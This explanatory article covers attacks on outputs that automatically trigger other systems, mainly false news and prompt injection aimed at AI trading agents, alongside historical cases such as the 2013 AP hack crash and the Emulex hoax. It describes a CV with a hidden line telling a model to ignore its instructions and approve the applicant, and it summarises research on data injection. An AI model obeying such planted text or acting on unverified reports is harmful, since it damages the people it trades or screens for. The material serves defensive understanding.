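# Attacks on AI Outputs That Automatically Trigger Other Systems

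## What changes when a program acts on another program's output?

Many computer systems act on another program's output without waiting for a person. A program's score of a news story can trigger a trade, and a weather station's reading can trigger an insurance payment. Someone who can influence the first output may therefore be able to cause the final action without breaking into the system that carries it out. Attacks of this kind are older than AI, and several of the clearest cases don't involve it. More recently, programs have begun to act on ordinary prose. A language model, such as GPT or Claude, is an AI system that reads and writes text, and an agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as placing orders or sending payments. In 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their trading accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com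 followed, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of attacks on agents that trade stocks.

### A false post, step by step

In a hypothetical example, someone posts on a public site that police have arrested the chief executive of a listed company. A language model that summarises news for investors adds the arrest to its summary. A second program reads the summaries and gives every company a risk score from 0 to 100, and this company's score jumps from 20 to 91. A trading program that holds the stock sells it, because its rule is to sell whenever the score passes 80.

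Nobody broke into any system, and every program worked as its builders intended. But evidence was lost at each step. The original post had clues that a careful reader might have weighed, such as an account that was three days old and had no followers. The summary included the claim but left out the details about the account. The number 91 contained none of this information, so the trading program had nothing in its input it could use to distinguish a real arrest from an invented one.

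The trading program is a downstream system, meaning that it takes another system's output as its input and acts on it. The risk program is also downstream of the summariser, though it only computes a number. The score of 91 is an automatic trigger, an output that starts an action in a downstream system with no person deciding. The operator could put a human checkpoint before the sale, a point where a person must approve the action before it happens. Or the operator could add an independent check, a test by a person or a program that uses evidence the attacker's input does not supply and can stop the action. Looking for a statement from the police or the company would count if the order waits for the answer.

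Requiring human approval doesn't automatically add an independent check. A trader who sees "risk 91, sell?" and clicks yes delays the sale by a few seconds but adds no evidence that the score is right. Searching for other posts about the arrest doesn't help much either, because the attacker can write those too.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research on agents, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) place one of their main safety boundaries where a model's decision becomes a real action. They argue that planning and acting should be separate enough that a bad decision can still be checked, delayed or blocked before it has effects. They also argue that one agent's message should not work as an unverified command to another.

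### Four ways in

An attacker can take over a source that the chain already trusts, as hackers did in April 2013 when they posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account. The attacker has to break into the source, but not into anyone's trading system. Because the false report comes from a genuine sender, confirming the sender does not show whether the report is true.

Publishing false content is easier. Wang and Saxena study the weakest attacker they can define, who can only post text where the agent's news pipeline will collect it: X, Reddit, investor forums, or a fake press-release wire. This attacker knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions and has no access to its brokerage account.

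Planting instructions, or prompt injection, also works through text, but the text gives the model new orders instead of a false report.

An attacker can tamper with a sensor or data feed without writing any prose. *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011) describes industrial control systems that adjust switching and manufacturing automatically from sensor readings, usually at remote sites with nobody present. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gives a small example without AI, a prepaid electricity meter that customers topped up with tokens from a shop. The designers protected the amount stored on the token but forgot to protect the tariff code. A token with a false tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour would keep a meter running almost forever, even though the meter did its arithmetic correctly.

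### False evidence and false orders

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates prompt injection with a job application in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's program instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, text that the recruiter supplied as data has worked as an instruction.

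Another candidate might hide nothing in her CV but claim a degree she does not have. The model compares the CV with the requirements, as the recruiter asked, and gives it a high score. This is information injection, in which false evidence leads a model to act wrongly while following its own instructions. The invented arrest is another example, but with money at stake.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a closely related distinction. It separates the instructions a model receives from the data, and splits the data into a trusted part (such as the sender's address, which the email service fills in) and an untrusted part (such as the body of the email, which anyone can write). The attacker's text always enters through the untrusted part. When instruction injection succeeds, the model's output is almost what it would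 have been if that text had been in the instructions, so the agent does the attacker's task. When data injection succeeds, the output is almost what it would have been if the text had been in the trusted data, so the agent still does the user's task, but with the attacker's data.

Terms are not entirely consistent across this literature. Choi and colleagues count data injection as a branch of prompt injection, in which the attacker forges some mark of trust, such as a sender's name. Wang and Saxena treat information injection as a separate threat. Their attacker does not need to forge such a mark, because the agent's job is to act on news from open channels.

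The difference affects which defences work. In an ordinary database, programmers can guarantee that the engine never runs a user's input as a command. They can't guarantee this with a language model, David C explains, because the model only predicts what text comes next. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what the system can do once it has gone wrong. But even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the invented degree, because the degree is data.

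Wang and Saxena argue that an attacker can exploit a trading agent by satisfying its policy, which is to treat news as evidence and act on it. A filter that checks only content cannot distinguish a false report of an arrest from a similar true one, and a filter strict enough to reject both would leave the agent unable to trade on news. Wang and Saxena say that provenance (verifiable evidence of where data came from) or the agent's own view of the market can distinguish the two.

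### What the attacker wants

When the final action is a trade, the obvious aim is profit, usually through short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender, making money if the price has fallen and losing money if it has risen. An attacker can therefore sell short, publish the bad news, and buy back after the programs have sold. One small account's order will hardly move a large company's share price, so the scheme needs many programs selling together or a stock that few people trade.

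Theft is more direct, because the triggered action transfers the money. Anderson and Needham describe a fraud, again without AI, against one of Britain's largest banks. Its cash machines, when working offline, checked a customer's PIN against data on the card, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal could put someone else's account number on his own card, enter his own PIN and draw the other person's money. The check ran correctly every time, but it wasn't independent, because all the evidence for it came from the attacker's own card.

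An attacker who wants disruption needs only to trigger a wrong action at a bad moment, such as a false alarm that stops a factory. The attacker does not need to hold a position in the market or own an account that receives the proceeds.

The attacker's remaining aim is to prevent an alarm or a shut-off. Satellite television companies used to broadcast a message that disabled a customer's card when the customer stopped paying. Attackers replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message, so the picture stayed on. Anderson and Needham put the cost of this and similar attacks on pay television at hundreds of millions of pounds. An operator who watches only for suspicious actions will miss such an attack, because its only effect is to stop an expected action from happening.

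### Accidents that need no attacker

Chains like these also fail without an attack. The best-known theory of why comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia article, summarises the theory in terms of two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when a link between parts leaves little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading.

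The argument is that parts fail because nothing people build is perfect, so designers add safeguards. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally interact in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the problem spreads before anyone understands it. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of them on its own, but together they produced correct yet misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

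Perrow calls such accidents normal because the possibility is inherent in the system, not because they are common. In the pure case, he writes, "no one did anything seriously wrong". Extra safeguards do not rule them out, because each one is another part that can fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

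In Perrow's classification, the four-link chain above is closer to a dam than to Three Mile Island. He classes dams as tightly coupled but simple. When one fails, people can see why but still cannot contain the failure. Chains become more complex when they interact. If the sale lowers the share price, and the risk program also reads prices, the chain's output becomes its input. If a hundred other programs use the same summary, its mistake reaches all of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists such closeness and similarity between agents as a risk in its own right, because errors spread faster among them. Still, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly cautions that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the actual interactions, which the label "tightly coupled" does not provide.

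### The reply from organisations that rarely fail

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines organisations that do dangerous, complicated work under severe time pressure and hardly ever fail badly. Its examples are an electricity grid, air traffic control and, above all, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where much of the crew is about twenty years old and nearly all of it changes every forty months or so. Rochlin and his colleagues credit the carriers' reliability to constant retraining, experienced petty officers who move between similar ships, and a rule that gives even the lowest-ranking person on deck the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations at once, without asking a superior. The Navy does not punish a wrong call.

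Perrow was not persuaded, and pointed to Scott Sagan's study of near misses in America's nuclear defences, which compared the two theories and found the high-reliability one inadequate. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, fault both camps for misclassifying their examples. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years and airliners seldom crash. Air traffic control was deliberately designed to be loosely coupled, but the high-reliability camp treated it as a tightly coupled system kept safe by good habits. Its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes.

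That criticism weakens much of Perrow's pessimism but not his diagnosis. Coupling is dangerous, but engineers largely choose it, usually because the tighter design is faster or cheaper. The operator of a chain of programs also chooses whether a score places an order directly or waits. That choice sets the coupling depth, the number of automatic steps between the last independent check (or the outside input, if there is none) and an action that is hard to undo. The carrier's stopping rule is harder to apply to such a chain because it relies on someone on the deck seeing the problem in time, and automatic triggers are meant to remove the need for a person there.

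### What a deliberate attacker adds

Both theories are mainly about bad luck, which usually doesn't bring together every condition a disaster needs. Perrow observes that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, where a gas release killed thousands of people, but only one did. The US government counted 17 releases in America over twenty years with the same potential. Each time, some other necessary condition was missing, such as the right wind direction or a population close by.

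An attacker does not have to wait for the conditions to coincide. Accidents strike at random, as Perrow wrote in 2011, while a strategic adversary picks the target. Anderson and Needham compare the security engineer's task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary causes such failures repeatedly. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety against attack.

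Backups also offer less protection. Redundancy works when the backup fails independently of the main part. Leveson and colleagues note that this assumption proved wrong on the space shuttle Challenger, where the failure of one seal led to the failure of its backup. Three news feeds will rarely make the same mistake by chance, but they may well carry the same lie if somebody posts it to all three. One of the attack types that Wang and Saxena test presents a single false conclusion as if several sources had reached it separately.

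Posting a false report takes almost no resources, and an attacker whose first report fails can post another. Perrow saw limits to what attackers could do, but he had in mind attackers who must get inside the machinery. Computers on the internet run so many different configurations that no single attack reaches them all, and he judged that sabotaging Iran's centrifuges took extraordinary resources for a single target.

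## How do trading programs read the news?

A program can trade on news without understanding much of it, as long as it can turn an article into a few numbers before the price moves. *News-based trading strategies* (2018) describes systems that combine live market data with language processing, pick out suitable announcements and trigger transactions. Banks also use such systems only to advise their traders, who still make the decisions.

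### From headline to order

Suppose a news wire carries the story of the invented arrest from the earlier example. The trading program has to work out which company the story concerns. Gap, Target and Apple are ordinary words as well as company names, so the program matches names to stock symbols or other fixed codes. A mistake here makes the program trade the wrong company's stock, even if the later steps work correctly.

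The program then scores the article's relevance to the company, since an article about an airline may mention Boeing only in passing. It also scores tone, meaning whether the news is good or bad for the company. Many systems score novelty too, because one event produces dozens of articles, and a program that treated each as new would keep selling on the same bad news.

Suppose a simple program multiplies the scores. The arrest story gets a relevance of 0.9 out of 1, a tone of −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a novelty of 1, so the product is −0.72. The program sells if the product is below −0.5 and the share price has fallen by less than 1% since the story appeared. A bigger fall would mean that other traders had already acted on the news. Both conditions hold, so the program sends a sell order. Ten minutes later, another wire carries the same story. Its novelty is only 0.1, so the product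 is about −0.07 and the program does not sell.

The price condition tests whether the trade can still make money, so it isn't an independent check on whether anyone has been arrested. Some rules instead wait for the price to start falling before they sell. That doesn't verify the story either, because the early fall may come from other programs that have read the same report.

Traders who buy the same scores can use them differently. In 2007 a supplier said in *News analytics*, a report by the trade magazine The Trade, that clients could weight scores by news source and adjust how long they expected the market to take to react. Weighting by source gives a reputable wire more influence than a forum, but it doesn't help when the reputable source makes the mistake.

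### Keywords, tags and language models

The oldest way to score tone is to count words from a list. A common formula divides the difference between the positive and negative counts by their total, so an article with 3 positive words and 9 negative ones scores (3 − 9) / 12 = −0.5. This method is fast and anyone can inspect it, but the list has to suit the subject. "Liability", "tax" and "cost" sound bad in general English but are routine in company reports. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a word list for such reports, after finding that almost three-quarters of the negative words on a widely used Harvard list were not usually negative in finance. Even a good list does badly with sentences like "the court cleared the company of fraud", where the word "fraud" counts against the company.

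With machine-readable news, the supplier does most of the interpreting and adds tags or scores that programs can act on. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters attach codes for companies and subjects to their stories. Thomson Reuters also sold scores for tone and novelty, and the analytics firm RavenPack sells scores computed from Dow Jones stories and other sources. The customer's program may never process the text of a story. According to *First to ‘read’ the news* (2015), by von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, such a service can tell traders within milliseconds whether an article is positive and whether it is relevant to a firm's value. The drawback is that every customer receives the supplier's mistakes at the same time.

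Language models can do the middle steps together. An operator can give one an article and ask in plain English which companies it affects and whether the news is good for them. The model takes account of the surrounding words, so it can classify being cleared of fraud as good news. It can also process a forum post or a rambling interview that no supplier has tagged. It is slower than a word count, so it is better suited to decisions that can wait a few seconds than to trades that depend on being first.

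That flexibility also lets trading programs read more of the open internet, where anyone can publish, and understanding text better does not make false reports easier to spot.

### Do the scores themselves move prices?

It's hard to tell from ordinary trading data whether programs that read the news affect prices. Good news raises both the score and the price, and the price might have risen just as much if no program had read the article. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), in *First to “Read” the News*, got round this by using a supplier's mistakes.

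The supplier had revised its software between releases, so the same article could have different scores in an old release and a newer one. Researchers could therefore look for articles that the newer software scored alike but that customers had originally received with different scores, some accurate and some not. If traders ignored the scores, the market should respond to both groups in much the same way. Because the content is comparable, a difference in response probably comes from the original scores.

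The scores made prices and trading volume react faster to news, and they reduced liquidity, which is how much can be traded without moving the price much. Inaccurate scores pushed prices the wrong way, but only slightly and briefly. In the 2018 version of the paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues report evidence that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, used the scores to bet on the direction of prices.

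The programs' effect was largest for press releases, which interested parties write about themselves. The 2018 version attributes this to timing and to language that algorithms can easily interpret, while the published version attributes it to the scores' ability to discount a press release's positive spin.

This is good causal evidence that a program's output can move a share price separately from the news it describes. The distortions were small and brief, but that offers limited reassurance about false articles. These distortions came from bad scores, which a trader could spot by opening the article and then trade against. A trader who opens a false article finds the same false claim that produced the score, so correction has to wait for evidence from elsewhere, such as a denial from the company.

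### Two false stories

On 25 August 2000, a false press release announced that the chief executive of Emulex, a Californian maker of networking equipment, had resigned, that the company was restating its profits as a loss, and that regulators were investigating it. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old, wrote it after he sold 3,000 Emulex shares short and the price rose, leaving him with a loss of nearly $100,000. He had recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases, and tricked its staff into sending this one out.

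Bloomberg and other news services repeated the story. Emulex shares fell from about $104 to $43 in 16 minutes, cutting the company's market value by roughly $2.2 billion, before Nasdaq halted trading. The company denied the report, and the shares recovered most of the loss the same day. By then Jakob had closed his short position and bought more shares while they were cheap, for a total profit of about $240,000. He pleaded guilty to fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

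This attack deliberately exploited a series of steps, but people carried out most of them. Internet Wire's staff accepted the release, journalists passed it on, and investors sold. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, probably added to the fall, but they respond only to the price and not to the news.

The United Airlines case had no attacker. In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune correctly reported that United's parent company had filed for bankruptcy. The company came out of bankruptcy in 2006. Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, the old article appeared in a list of popular stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. According to the Tribune Company, traffic was so light that a single visit was enough to list it. Google's news crawler followed the link, found no 2002 date on the page and indexed the story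 as new.

On Monday morning an employee of a small investment research firm found the story through Google and posted a summary on Bloomberg's financial news service. United's shares fell as much as 76% within minutes, from about $12 to $3, and Nasdaq halted trading. The shares ended the day down 11.2%, even though it was widely known by then that the story was six years old. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) found that they took about a week to return to the range that a simple pricing model predicted.

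One program promoted the article and another gave it the wrong date. A person then passed it on to traders. Commentators at the time blamed trading programs for the crash that followed. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but people at Bloomberg terminals can also sell very quickly, so the speed doesn't show how much of the selling was automatic.

A novelty score might not have helped, because such scores usually compare an item only with the news of the last few days. Checking public court records for a new bankruptcy filing would have helped, because there wasn't one. In both cases the trading halt gave people time to make such checks, but it came after most of the fall.

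### Companies that write for machine readers

Jakob lied to people, but companies can also influence how programs read them without lying, and there is evidence that they do. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the reports that American companies file with regulators. They estimated how much machines read each company's filings from how often programs downloaded them and how many of the company's shares belonged to investors with AI capabilities. Companies with more machine readers wrote filings that were easier for programs to process and toned down language that algorithms would score as negative.

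That pattern might arise simply because companies that attract computerised investors had better news to report. Cao and colleagues therefore examined what happened after Loughran and McDonald published their word list in 2011, which let companies see which words a finance-specific program was likely to count against them. The 2020 working paper compares those words with words that only a dictionary meant for human readers treats as negative. Companies with many machine readers avoided the listed words more. Better business results should have reduced both kinds of word, so the difference suggests that companies were responding to the list. The published paper uses the 2018 release of BERT, a language model, as a further test of the same kind.

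Executives seem to adjust their voices too. At companies with high machine readership, audio software rated their speech as more positive and excited. A company can improve a filing's score without changing the facts in it, and a trading program that receives only the score cannot distinguish improved wording from improved business results. Cao and colleagues warn that such feedback could lead to manipulation and collusion as well as to clearer reports. A known scoring rule also helps someone who is inventing a story, because they can predict how a program is likely to score it.

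### AI agents in ordinary brokerage accounts

Until recently, mostly professional firms traded on machine-read news. In 2026, Robinhood and other brokers opened this kind of trading to ordinary customers by launching connections for AI agents. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, found that seven of the 14 brokers she tests offer an official agent connection, all launched that year. Robinhood announced in September that more than 150,000 of its customers had opened accounts for agents since May.

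Some of these customers will have their agents read the news. One sample request in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* has the agent make the case for and against a stock using news, recent prices and social sentiment, which in practice means what strangers are posting. That request is only for analysis, but Robinhood warns on the same page that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

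Whether a person approves each order depends on the broker and the product. The position in early November 2026 was as follows.

| Product | Does the customer have to approve each order? |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, built-in agents | Yes, unless the customer turns approvals off |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Not by default, according to Inskip; the approval setting was still reaching customers |
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | Yes, the customer submits every order |
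| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | No |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | No, the customer approves a strategy once |
| Public, outside agents | No, according to Inskip, though Public tells customers to review the details |

Inskip found that Robinhood turns on trade approvals by default only for its built-in agents. The company's product page for those agents, *Put institutional power to work*, is easy to misread because it advertises approvals as "turned on by default" and mentions outside agents just below. But Robinhood confines every agent's trades to a separate account, which limits the loss to what the customer has put there.

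Interactive Brokers began more cautiously, with clients approving every trade when it announced its connection to Claude in June 2026. In October it added Autonomous Trading, which removes that step. According to the company's *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, a client must first approve and submit at least ten of the agent's orders, worth $100 or more each, over two weeks. The agent then trades from a separate pot of cash and cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. The ban on penny stocks matters here because thinly traded shares are the easiest for a false story to move. But Interactive Brokers warns that an agent working through the client's web browser gets full control of the account and is not bound by these limits.

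An agent can also react to false news without reading it. One of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions is to sell any stock that falls 15% below what the client paid for it. If a false report frightens other traders into selling and the price falls that far, the agent will sell too.

The brokerage Public requires the least human involvement. Under its *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, a customer describes a strategy and confirms it once. Public then makes trades without warning the customer or waiting for approval, and nobody can reverse a completed trade. A trade may depend on news or other outside data, which Public does not verify. If a false article triggers a trade, the agreement makes the customer responsible for any loss.

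Some confirmation steps don't involve a person. At tastytrade, another broker in Inskip's tests, an agent must rehearse an order and obtain a code before it can submit the real one. The code lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so an agent can't rehearse buying one share and then use the code to buy a thousand. But the agent requests and uses the code itself, and tastytrade states that this is not human approval. The step guards against a garbled order, but an agent misled by a false story will rehearse the wrong trade and then place it.

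American law has not yet adapted to any of this. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman, asked federal regulators when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether agents that help customers trade must act in those customers' best interest.

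## What caused the crash after the hacked tweet of April 2013?

Shortly after one in the afternoon on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% in two minutes, then recovered almost as quickly when journalists denied the report. There is less evidence than many accounts imply that trading programs caused the fall by reading the tweet and selling. Language models played no part, and any programs that did read the tweet would have searched it for keywords.

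### Ten minutes on a Tuesday afternoon

According to The Hill's *Markets watchdog*, the hackers got in by phishing, tricking someone into giving up access with a deceptive message. The times below come from *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), a study of trading in Toronto that day, and from two news reports: *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013) and Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

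| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:07:50 | The false report appears on the Associated Press account |
| By 13:10 | The S&P 500 has fallen from about 1,578 to 1,563 |
| 13:10:02 | An Associated Press reporter tweets that hackers sent the report |
| 13:10:06 | A correspondent inside the White House tweets that the account seems hacked |
| About 13:13 | The S&P 500 has recovered |
| 13:18 | The Dow has recovered all its losses |

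The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143 points, from 14,697 to 14,554. Oil fell too, while gold, the dollar and US government bonds rose.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost about $136 billion in value. That figure applies the fall in price to every share in the index, whether or not it was sold, so it doesn't measure what sellers lost. Investors who kept their shares had lost nothing by 1:20 p.m. The losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, some of them probably through automatic stop-loss orders. In *Meltdown Moments* (Chilton, 2013), a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, judged that high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered.

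### Did programs read the tweet and sell?

Two weeks after the crash, Rogow (2013) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* that a program searching for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" had set off the selling, and that faster firms' programs, which follow price movements, had made it worse. Programmers and traders told Rogow that the first seller could have been a small firm, and one thought that any computer science student could have written the software in less than a day. But Rogow also reported that regulators had not identified the firm or firms involved, so this account of the seller was plausible but unconfirmed.

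A supplier called StreamBase had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009, according to *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013). According to Dawn's report, Rich Brown, who ran the Thomson Reuters unit that sold machine-readable news, thought that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but that even the slowest program would catch them in combination with "White House". But his own service left Twitter out of its feeds because most tweets were useless to traders.

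The timing makes it less likely that the fastest trading programs started the crash. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds. At an advisory committee meeting that the CFTC (2013) held a week after the crash, committee member Keith Fishe also thought the delay made it unlikely that a program had traded directly on the tweet. Larry Tabb, founder of the research firm Tabb Group, added that few firms were trading on information from Twitter yet. He explained that paid news feeds have a fixed structure, while a program that processes tweets has to work out who is writing and whether they know anything.

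A slower program could still explain the fifteen seconds. A small firm's software might have checked Twitter only every few seconds, or waited until enough people had retweeted the report.

### Did people sell first?

A person can also read twelve words and place an order in 15 seconds. Hunsader thought people made the first trades and programs then followed the falling price. He thought some of those programs may have already accounted for the bad news and so sold sooner than usual.

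Traders' recollections give mixed evidence about the cause. In The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013), Art Nolan, a broker on the trading floor in Chicago, describes ringing phones and shouting. His customers had seen the Associated Press report and were calling for confirmation, while stock-index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index, traded in enormous volume. More than 620,000 of the most popular S&P 500 contracts changed hands between 1:09 and 1:12.

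Traders who called for confirmation may not have sold, however, and some professionals bought. Rick Fier, who directed share trading at Conifer Securities, told Wang and colleagues that he had bought during the fall and that no human believed the story. Adam Sussman, Tabb Group's head of research, argued that professional investors would have looked for a matching report from Bloomberg or Reuters before they sold anything substantial. The weakness of this testimony is that traders who did sell on a false tweet had little reason to tell a journalist.

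People could have started the fall without selling. Some experts in Dawn's report thought that human buyers had paused to read the tweet, and that programs had treated the pause as a sign that prices were about to drop.

### Did the buyers disappear?

Modest selling can push a price down a long way if the standing offers to buy disappear. Market makers supply many of those offers. They quote one price at which they will buy and a slightly higher one at which they will sell, and they earn the difference, called the spread. A market maker who leaves an old quote in place after alarming news may buy shares for more than they are now worth, so it is safer to cancel the quote at once and check the news afterwards.

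Hunsader estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, faster than in the Flash Crash of 2010. He probably meant waiting orders, since trades were being completed at a very high rate. Both people and programs withdrew orders. Paul Sacks, a gold trader in New York, told reporters in an account published in The Fiscal Times that he had pulled all his bids and offers as soon as gold started trading strangely, because he wanted to know why.

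Bryan Durkin of CME Group, which runs the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, gave the CFTC committee a very different account. He reported that the main contract fell from 1573 to 1557 and returned to 1573 within five minutes, with "a great deal of liquidity" throughout and no gaps between one price and the next. CME's automatic stops, which respond to sudden gaps, did not trigger, which supports his account, although an exchange has an interest in describing its own market as orderly. Both accounts could be accurate, because liquidity can dry up in gold or in individual shares while index futures still trade freely.

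Baldauf and Mollner have the most detailed data. The Toronto Stock Exchange gave them a complete record of that day's trades, which identified the brokerage on each side unless it had chosen to stay anonymous. They ranked the brokerages by speed, using each one's share of the trading at newly set prices that morning. Then they counted how often each brokerage supplied liquidity, meaning that someone else's incoming order traded against one it had already placed.

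In the half-minute around the tweet, a typical faster brokerage supplied about 12 fewer lots (usually 100 shares each) a second than a slower one, after allowing for how much each had traded that morning. Over the next 110 seconds, it supplied about 46 more lots a second. So the fast market makers pulled back for a few seconds and returned at new prices, leaving slower competitors to trade at the old ones.

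Baldauf and Mollner also followed a Toronto fund that tracks the S&P 500. Its spread had nearly always been one cent, the minimum, and after the tweet it was only occasionally wider. Yet the fund's price fell 0.95% in just over two minutes. The narrow spread suggests that buyers had not abandoned the market. In Toronto, at least, the price seems to have fallen mainly because traders marked it down, with a shortage of buyers playing a smaller part.

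Fast brokerages also pulled back from shares whose prices never moved. Baldauf and Mollner suggest that a fast market maker can't fully interpret news, so it cancels its orders in case the price moves. If so, a program would be acting on news without establishing what it meant, let alone whether it was true. But each brokerage trades for many clients, and the Toronto programs may have been reacting to prices in New York. The study therefore cannot show who sold first, or whether any program processed the tweet.

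### What nobody has proved

The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. Some people, or some fairly slow programs, sold or stopped buying because of the tweet. Programs that follow prices joined in, while fast market makers cancelled their quotes and returned with lower ones. No one has proved who sold first, or that keyword programs were among the first sellers. The CFTC examined five minutes of trading in 28 futures contracts, but after that inquiry began, Rogow reported that regulators had not identified any firm.

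The market may not have overreacted. If a real attack on the White House would have cut share prices by 5%, and traders saw a one-in-five chance that the Associated Press was right, the expected fall would be 0.2 × 5% = 1%, about what happened. At the CFTC meeting, committee member Cliff Lewis asked what price movement would have been reasonable if the report had been true, but nobody offered a figure.

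Karppi and Crawford also do not name a cause in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*. They analysed what commentators wrote about the crash and concluded that its speed and the secrecy of trading software make causal claims difficult. They distinguish programs that mine Twitter for information from programs that make trades and move prices. They argue that Twitter is becoming more powerful because it connects human conversation to automated computation in ways that are emotionally contagious and highly volatile.

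In R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015), Karppi describes the crash as a case of algorithms working as designed. That is a fair description of programs that follow prices or cancel quotes, but applying it to programs that read the tweet assumes that such programs took part, which is in doubt.

### The hackers and their motive

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility for the tweet. American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men in March 2016, as announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*. The charges against two of them, Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar, included a hoax about a terrorist attack. In the announcement, prosecutors attributed the tweet to "a member of the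 conspiracy" without specifying which one.

A grand jury indicted Agha and Dardar on 11 counts in May 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*. The Washington Times (2018) reported that both were still at large and that prosecutors acted then because a five-year time limit on some of the crimes was about to expire. The third man, Peter Romar, had pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to receive extortion money and to gain unlawful access to computers, according to the department's *Syrian Electronic Army Hacker Pleads Guilty*. His plea therefore does not establish who sent the tweet.

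Prosecutors alleged that Agha and Dardar wanted to spread propaganda for Assad's government and to retaliate against its critics. The Justice Department did not mention any trading on the tweet in its announcements. The hackers may not have been thinking about share prices, in which case the market's fall was a side effect of an attack on a news organisation.

### The false tariff headline of April 2025

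On the morning of 7 April 2025, American shares were falling after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on the country's trading partners. At about 8:30 a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. By 10:11 a false headline was circulating that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, and had lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

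Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced the headline's spread. The first known post, at 10:11, came from an account with fewer than 700 followers. But the market had started climbing at 10:09, so that post can't have started the rise. The account's owner later wrote that unnamed "trading desks" had begun sending the headline around at 10:09.

At 10:13 an anonymous account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the headline to about 850,000 followers. The person behind it told the Wall Street Journal that they had found nothing on the main news wires. They had judged the headline reliable partly because the market had already risen 4.5%, although the rumour had caused that rise.

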